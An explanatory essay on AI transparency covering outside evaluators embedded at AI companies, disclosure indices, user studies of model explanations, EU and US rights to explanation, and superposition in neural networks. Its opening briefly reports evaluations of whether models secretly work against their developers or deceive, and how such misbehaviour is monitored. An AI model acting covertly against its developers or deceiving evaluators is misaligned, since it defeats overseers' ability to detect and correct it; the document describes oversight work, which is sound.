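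Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could work secretly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring logs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of models.

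Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read their raw reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

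The assessor also has some protections. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is close to what Casper, Ezell and colleagues asked for in 2024.

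Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. The assessors may therefore learn about an unrecorded problem in casual conversation with an employee but be unable to publish it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outsiders. Transluce's announcement likewise describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of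 them.

Most of this access concerns how models behave, how the company trained them and how it monitors them. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main task is to study the network's internals. If Anthropic closes the gap between the evaluators and the company, the evaluators will understand the model as well as its developers do. That would remove secrecy as an obstacle for six people, but the model would be transparent to them in Lipton's sense only if it were already transparent to Anthropic's staff.

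### What everyone else gets

The assessors' reports will not replace public disclosure, as Transluce itself says. An auditor can verify a company's claim only if the claim is precise and there is an accepted way to test it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that neither condition holds for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that people with different views can examine it. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors and malicious users is a reason to withhold some of the evidence, but outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary.

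Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers revised the criteria and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

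Despite its name, the index measures disclosure, which helps some people more than the weights would. A past applicant who wants to know whether a lab trained on their data, or a doctor who wants to know how a model was tested, would find the answer in documentation if the company published it.

Some public tools require less technical skill. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can explore the insides of certain open-weight models without writing code. A visitor can type in a sentence and see which features it activates. A feature here is a property of the text that the network represents. The visitor can also read other passages that activate the same feature, or strengthen a feature and watch the model's answers change. Each feature has a short label in plain English. Language models write many of these labels from the passages, and the labels can be wrong.

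## Do people judge a model better when they can see how it works?

A label on Neuronpedia, or the weights of a small model, may give people the impression that they understand the model. Researchers test whether they do by giving them tasks. A loan officer who understood the lender's model might be able to predict its answer for the next applicant, or notice when it has made a mistake. The officer might also follow its advice when the advice is good and override it when it is bad, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Or the officer might only feel that they understand the model. In experiments, one of these four often improves while another stays the same or gets worse.

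### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

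In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups did. This makes sense, because the model started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

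However, they didn't follow the model any more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw an eight-input model with hidden weights strayed about as far from its predictions. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, far too much for such a small apartment. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though the weight that caused the mistake was on their screens. On the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't clearly differ in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

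The later experiments tested possible reasons for this:

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did visible weights make people less likely to correct the three-bathroom prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
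| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them so much to look at. The effect of the warning supports this, as does an unplanned comparison in which people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following the model and pricing ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess at the model's output, which was still on the screen when they estimated the price.

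People were better at predicting the small visible model in both experiments that measured this, but in the first three experiments they followed it no more closely than the large hidden one. They were worse at correcting a visible model's errors in three of the four experiments, so this harm seems to depend on how people use the model. All four experiments used the same few models and the same kind of decision, and participants received a flat fee regardless of how accurate their estimates were.

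### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

If too much information is the problem, designers need to know what to cut. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using if-then rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a suitable food or drug, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation.

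The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. A set of rules might, for example, define "tired" as "yawning, or quiet in the evening" and then use "tired" in later rules. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each line added only about 1 second. Repeated conditions had no clear effect. People were also faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of naming it, although naming it made the individual rules shorter.

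None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. That may be because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, and analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over an answer. People got more questions wrong when asked about the effect of a change than when asked to apply the rules. This matters for refused loan applicants, who usually want to know what would have changed the decision.

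*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports earlier experiments by the same group, also found that new concepts slowed people down and that complexity had little effect on their accuracy. Counting a model's parts, as Billa and colleagues did with tree size, may therefore be a misleading measure of interpretability. A short set of rules full of new concepts may be harder to use than a longer set without them.

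### Do explanations help people predict a neural network?

Nobody can work through a large network by hand, but an explanation might still help people predict its output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They call the ability to predict a model's output "simulatability". Their definition is less demanding than Lipton's, because someone can predict an output correctly without being able to calculate it.

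One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the other test, students saw a case and the network's output, then predicted its output for an altered version of the case. The network got about half the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

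Without explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the network's outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one case, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points. No other method clearly helped, nor did a combination of four.

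Even the two successes are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and about one would look successful by chance if none of the methods worked. But the margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed some real benefits.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not clearly go with better predictions. For example, the combined explanations were among the highest rated but didn't clearly help. So a company that asks users whether they like an explanation may learn little about whether it works.

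### Explanations from language models

People often ask language models questions that they can't answer themselves, so they can't easily check the reply. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with high-school graduates and questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different material with the answers:

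| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half the answers were wrong.)

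Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". That fits the one-sided explanations fairly well, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. It fits the full reasoning less well, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. The paper also says that explanations increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation.

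Only arguments for and against the answer noticeably reduced how many wrong answers people accepted. But with about 200 judgements in each group, chance could easily produce differences of six or seven points, so the ranking of the explanations is uncertain. No explanation seems to have helped much, since even in the best groups people misjudged four answers in ten, compared with the five in ten they would get wrong by guessing.

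Palod and colleagues describe two other studies that support the concern about persuasion. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations from older AI systems made people agree with the system whether or not it was right, and Kim and colleagues found the same for language models on general-knowledge questions. But citing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. A source gives the user something to check, which the model's own argument may not.

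*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measured how well people felt they understood an AI system and how well they actually did. People who used explanation interfaces felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly explains why they relied on it too much. But people who actually knew more about how the system used its inputs made better decisions with its help. Whether explanations help or harm may therefore depend on whether they teach people something or only make them feel informed.

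### Data scientists and planted faults

Rudin argues that analysts who can read a model will notice errors in the data and fix them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. One of the researchers was Rich Caruana, whose additive model displayed the asthma pattern. The participants received a dataset about people's incomes, a trained model and a tool for examining it. Six used an additive model with its graphs, and five used a sum of many decision trees with SHAP plots, which show approximate Shapley values.

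The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

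Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw plots relabelled so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so their confidence depended at least partly on what the plots showed. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and no less likely to consider the model ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

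Participants read the additive model's graphs more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less mental effort. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though the two tools also differed in design. Participants who were more confident in their understanding answered more of the factual questions about the plots correctly. But people can read a plot correctly without understanding its scores, and fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on any of the plots represented.

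Caruana and colleagues, who caught the asthma pattern, were looking for such patterns and knew what asthma does. Data scientists with less time and less knowledge of the subject may look at a similar graph and make up a reason for the pattern.

### Does expertise protect against over-trust?

In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, but the relationship was weak. One participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged plots, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

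*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without an AI background. The first group was 96 students on a university AI course, and the second was 83 people from Mechanical Turk who knew nothing about programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers.

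The numbers were the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring, so they were the only explanation that came from the mechanism that chose the moves. A separate language system, designed to sound like a person thinking aloud, wrote the plain-English reasons. Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons, although its explanation was the least connected to how it chose its moves.

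Both groups also read too much into the numbers. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but judged it more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, although a list of estimates doesn't show why the program rates one move above another. Some people without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. The students were more likely than the other group to rank the numbers highly.

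Ehsan and colleagues measured only opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the students would have made worse decisions. Students halfway through a degree may also respond differently from experienced engineers. But *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* also found that people with a machine-learning background trusted the AI system more. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes to AI are a better predictor than their demographics of whether they catch its errors, and that enthusiasts rely on it too much.

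Technical training therefore seems to help people read an explanation, but it doesn't reliably make them suspicious of it. It may even give them more reasons to believe that a column of numbers must mean something.

### Doctors and chess grandmasters

Experts in the subject of a decision can also compare the model's answer with what they already know, but they may still trust it too much. Lage and colleagues report that, in a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise on clinical decisions, very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A hospital that wants doctors to use such a system may therefore be tempted to add detail that makes them check its advice less carefully.

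Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead tried to teach experts something the model had learned and they hadn't. The model was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The researchers searched its activations for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept patterns containing information absent from human games, checked that another program could learn from them, and turned each one into a set of chess puzzles.

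Four of the world's top grandmasters tried the puzzles and studied AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture a piece on the king's side with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying such examples, all four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind those moves.

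This is the most encouraging result about experts, because it shows that people can learn from a network without being able to read it. The grandmasters worked out the general idea from examples, without seeing the network's weights. But there were only four of them, and they are exceptionally good at finding patterns in chess positions. The experiment also measured their agreement with AlphaZero, not their ability to catch its mistakes. Agreeing with AlphaZero is usually wise in chess, because it is far stronger than any human and people can check its plans by playing them out. A doctor who learned to agree with a diagnostic model in the same way might also learn its errors.

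### Poor explanations or poor experiments?

Supporters of transparency can reply that many of these experiments tested bad interfaces. The data scientists, for example, complained that related plots used different scales and that the scores lacked clear labels. In the apartment experiments, a two-sentence warning removed the harm from showing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

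*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) gives another example of a better interface. In a small interview study, people saw which words a model had used to identify fake reviews. They often couldn't see why a word mattered, so they ignored it or invented an explanation unrelated to the model. When a language model described the broader patterns behind the words, people began to reason about those patterns and compare the model's reasoning with their own. They didn't accept every description, but they tended to accept those that matched their existing beliefs.

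Many of the tasks were also artificial. People pricing apartments for a flat fee, or choosing dinner for an alien, have little reason to study a model closely. They also spend less than an hour with it, while a loan officer might use one model for years. Palod and colleagues chose questions that participants couldn't check and a model that was wrong half the time. Results from that setting may not apply to a professional who uses an accurate model and can check its answers.

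These objections have some merit, but they don't explain all the results. Kaur and colleagues gave working data scientists two popular tools, realistic data and a tutorial, and most still missed most of the planted faults. An explanation that works only with an interface nobody has built yet doesn't help people who use today's tools. The objections are a good reason to keep testing, as the researchers recommend, but they don't justify assuming that a visible model will help.

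Most of the experiments measured whether transparency helps the person making each decision, but it can also help people who check the model for flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Participants with a dozen apartments to price missed a flaw that researchers with time to study the model could predict. Similarly, one analyst who finds an asthma rule can correct the model for a whole hospital, even if the doctors who use it never look at a graph.

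## What does the law entitle each person to be told?

Analysts who can inspect a bank's model may find flaws that applicants can't see, but they usually work for the bank, so applicants depend on what the law requires the bank to tell them. The law in the European Union and the United States treats applicants, businesses and regulators differently, and several of the newest EU rules have not yet taken effect.

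### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing them credit. The organisation responsible must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it collects the person's data and later on request. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can also give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 judgment extended these rules to credit scores, so that a score now counts as an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

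The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information", but the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency had already told CK, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. The court ruled against it in 2019. The agency still told her nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court. By then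 there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it showed that her credit standing was very good.

The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need, and the list included her personal data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have recalculated her score, so the model might have been simulatable for her.

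The Court of Justice did not require this, but it held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

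A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

These rules may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still before the European Parliament in August.

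### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must explain why they refused an applicant credit, but they don't have to explain the model they used. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

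The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The invented lender's applicant scores 6 points for three late payments and 2 for a debt ratio of 0.4, and the total of 8 is above the limit of 7. Suppose people who only just pass average 4 points for late payments and 2.5 for debt. The applicant is worse than them on late payments but better on debt, so only late payments count as a reason. If all applicants average 5 points for late payments and 0.5 for debt, the applicant is 1 point worse than average on late payments and 1.5 points worse on debt, so debt becomes the main reason. Both explanations are lawful, and they differ because, as with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline.

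The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the view that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In a circular the following year, it told lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason didn't reflect the real one.

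On 12 May 2025 the regulator withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars, which are listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders that use neural networks must still give specific and accurate reasons. But the regulator no longer officially states that lenders may not use a model too complex to explain.

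### A European right that may not work yet

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its own right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation that uses an AI system (a "deployer") for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment and hiring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

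Article 86 can apply even when a person made the final decision, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer based the decision on a score. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, points out that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

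Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and it seems not to cover any system yet, because William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed.

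Many systems may remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could apparently keep using an unchanged scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 entitles a phone company's customer to know. Another case, quoted by EU Law Radar, concerns whether an expert satisfies the right by checking an AI system's result against their own professional experience. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

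### What businesses and authorities can obtain

A bank that buys a scoring system may know little more about it than its applicants do. Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier's instructions will have to cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. But Article 13 is among the postponed rules, so for now what the bank is told depends on its contract.

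The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are further along. They apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 53, developers must document how they built and tested a model and give this documentation to authorities on request. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The duties began in August 2025, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

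The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Unlike the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let in voluntarily, the Office can seek a fine if the developer refuses.

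The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over certain finished products, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. The Office can order a company to provide access to such a product and explain it. A company that resists an investigation could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### One refused loan

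Suppose the invented lender is an EU bank that bought its scoring system from a supplier, and the system automatically refused the same applicant. The table shows what each party could demand.

| Who asks | From whom | In December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Bank | Their own data, an explanation and human review | Article 86 as well, if no other EU law already gives the right |
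| Bank | Supplier | What the contract provides | Instructions on accuracy, limits and use |
| Data protection authority | Bank and supplier | Everything it needs for its work, including trade secrets | The same |
| Authority for high-risk systems | Supplier | Little, as the classification doesn't apply yet | Technical documentation and training data |
| AI Office | Developer of any general-purpose model inside the system | Documentation and, if necessary, access to the model | The same |

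(The last column assumes that the supplier changes the system significantly after that date or brings out a new one.)

The bank could tell the applicant that they would have been approved with one fewer late payment, which would have lowered the score to 6, or with a debt ratio of 0.2, which would have lowered it to 7. If one of the late payments was the bank's own mistake, the applicant knows that the mistake caused the rejection. They can have the record corrected and ask a person to review the decision without learning that the weights are 2 and 5.

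If a loan officer had made the final decision and given the score little weight, the GDPR's right might not apply. A newer EU directive on consumer credit partly fills this gap by entitling borrowers to an explanation and a human review if the credit assessment involved any automated processing. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Because of this directive, Article 86 may add little for consumer loans.

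National equality bodies can also obtain documents that suppliers of high-risk systems have to keep, but they have to ask the authority responsible for those systems, which can request the documents from the supplier or the bank. An equality body that suspected the bank of discrimination would need these documents, because one applicant's explanation can't show how the system treats everyone else.

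### Would an unfaithful explanation be enough?

Most of these duties towards applicants call for what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation. An American notice gives reasons for one refusal and doesn't describe the model. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the bank's procedure and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could give without knowing how its model works inside. Article 13 uses the word "transparent", but good instructions and an explanation tool might satisfy it. The duties on general-purpose models concern disclosure and access. They give the AI Office material to study but don't require anyone to understand the network.

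It is harder to tell whether the GDPR requires transparency. A "procedure" that a company "actually applied" sounds like a mechanism, which would mean that it does. On this strict reading, a bank that can't say what principles its neural network follows is not allowed to let the network decide alone. On a looser reading, a counterfactual is enough, and a bank can get one from any model by changing the inputs and running it again. The Court's suggestion about changed data favours the looser reading, but the Court left the assessment in CK's case to the Austrian court.

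An explanation that misstates why the model refused someone would fail on either reading and would also break the American accuracy rule. But an applicant would rarely find out. CK had reason to be suspicious only because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. None of these laws requires the bank to send the applicant evidence that its explanation is faithful. The withdrawn American footnote on validating post-hoc methods came closest to requiring lenders to have such evidence.

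An explanation can also be accurate but misleading. If an American lender used Shapley values to choose its reasons and listed "income", the notice might be lawful, because the lender need not say how a factor affected the decision. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values can't reliably show whether earning more would help. A counterfactual is safer because the lender can test it by running the model.

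### Does the right exist, and does it help?

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi pointed out that the words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, a non-binding part of the regulation's introduction. They read the binding articles as entitling people only to general information about how a system works. Others replied that people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice adopted that argument in CK's case, which settles the matter for decisions the GDPR covers, though it is still undecided how detailed the explanation must be.

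It is more doubtful whether the right helps. BEUC argues that consumers need explanations to detect errors or discrimination and to decide whether to complain, and that having to explain decisions gives companies a reason to use fairer systems. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request for an explanation.

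Sceptics doubt that individuals can do much with what they receive. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that most people lack the time and expertise to use explanations of algorithms, and that relying on individual rights could distract from stronger remedies such as audits and better design. A commentary published by AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. CK's experience supports the sceptics, since she was still fighting for an explanation in 2025, six years after a court ruled in her favour.

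Explanations are most useful to people who can recognise a mistake in them, such as an applicant who knows that a late payment cited in the explanation never happened. They are much less useful for detecting discrimination, which shows up only when someone compares many applicants. An authority with access to the model and its records could make that comparison, and a complaint from one refused applicant may prompt it to do so.

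## Do the parts of a neural network have meanings its builders can read?

An authority that compares thousands of a lender's decisions can detect discrimination without knowing what any part of the model does. If the model is a large neural network, its developer may not know what the parts do either. Lipton's test for decomposability requires a true, plain-language description of every input, parameter and calculation. Nobody has written such a description for a large network, although the developers can see all the weights.

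Training sets the weights, so no person decides what each one is for. People can often work out what the weights in the first layer of an image network do, because those weights multiply pixels. Displaying a neuron's weights as a small picture may show that it responds to a vertical edge or a patch of orange. A weight in a later layer multiplies another neuron's activation, so its meaning is clear only if that neuron's meaning is clear.

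A language model is hard to read even at its input, where each token becomes a long list of numbers that are also learned in training. Researchers call this list the residual stream, because every layer reads it and adds to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, none of them labeled. Each neuron has 12,288 weights: two sets of 4,096 for reading the list and one for adding to it.

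### The neuron for cats and cars

To find out what a neuron does, researchers run the network on many inputs, collect the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what those inputs have in common. They can then test their guess by altering the inputs or switching the neuron off. This works for many neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Some respond to curves, for example, and others to dogs' heads.

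One neuron, however, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues concluded in *Zoom In* (2020) that it wasn't responding to anything cats and cars have in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A high activation in this neuron doesn't reveal whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and no single description fits the weights that connect it to the next layer.

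*Zoom In* also described a neuron that detected only cars. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car signal across neurons that mostly responded to dogs. The proposed explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents each feature by a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features.

### Three features in two neurons

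Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to keep track of cats, cars and trees. It can represent each feature by a pair of activations. Drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, the pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture of a cat sets the first neuron to 1 and the second to 0. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For the cat picture, this gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car" and "tree". The later layer gets the right answer even though there are more features than neurons. But neither neuron has a simple meaning, since the first one rises for cats and falls for both cars and trees.

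A picture of a cat and a car produces the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads 0.5 for each feature instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each one appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain two or more. Larger networks can pack features with less interference, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

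In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron matched one feature of the input. They trained very small networks to see when this fails. The networks used superposition and arranged their features in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

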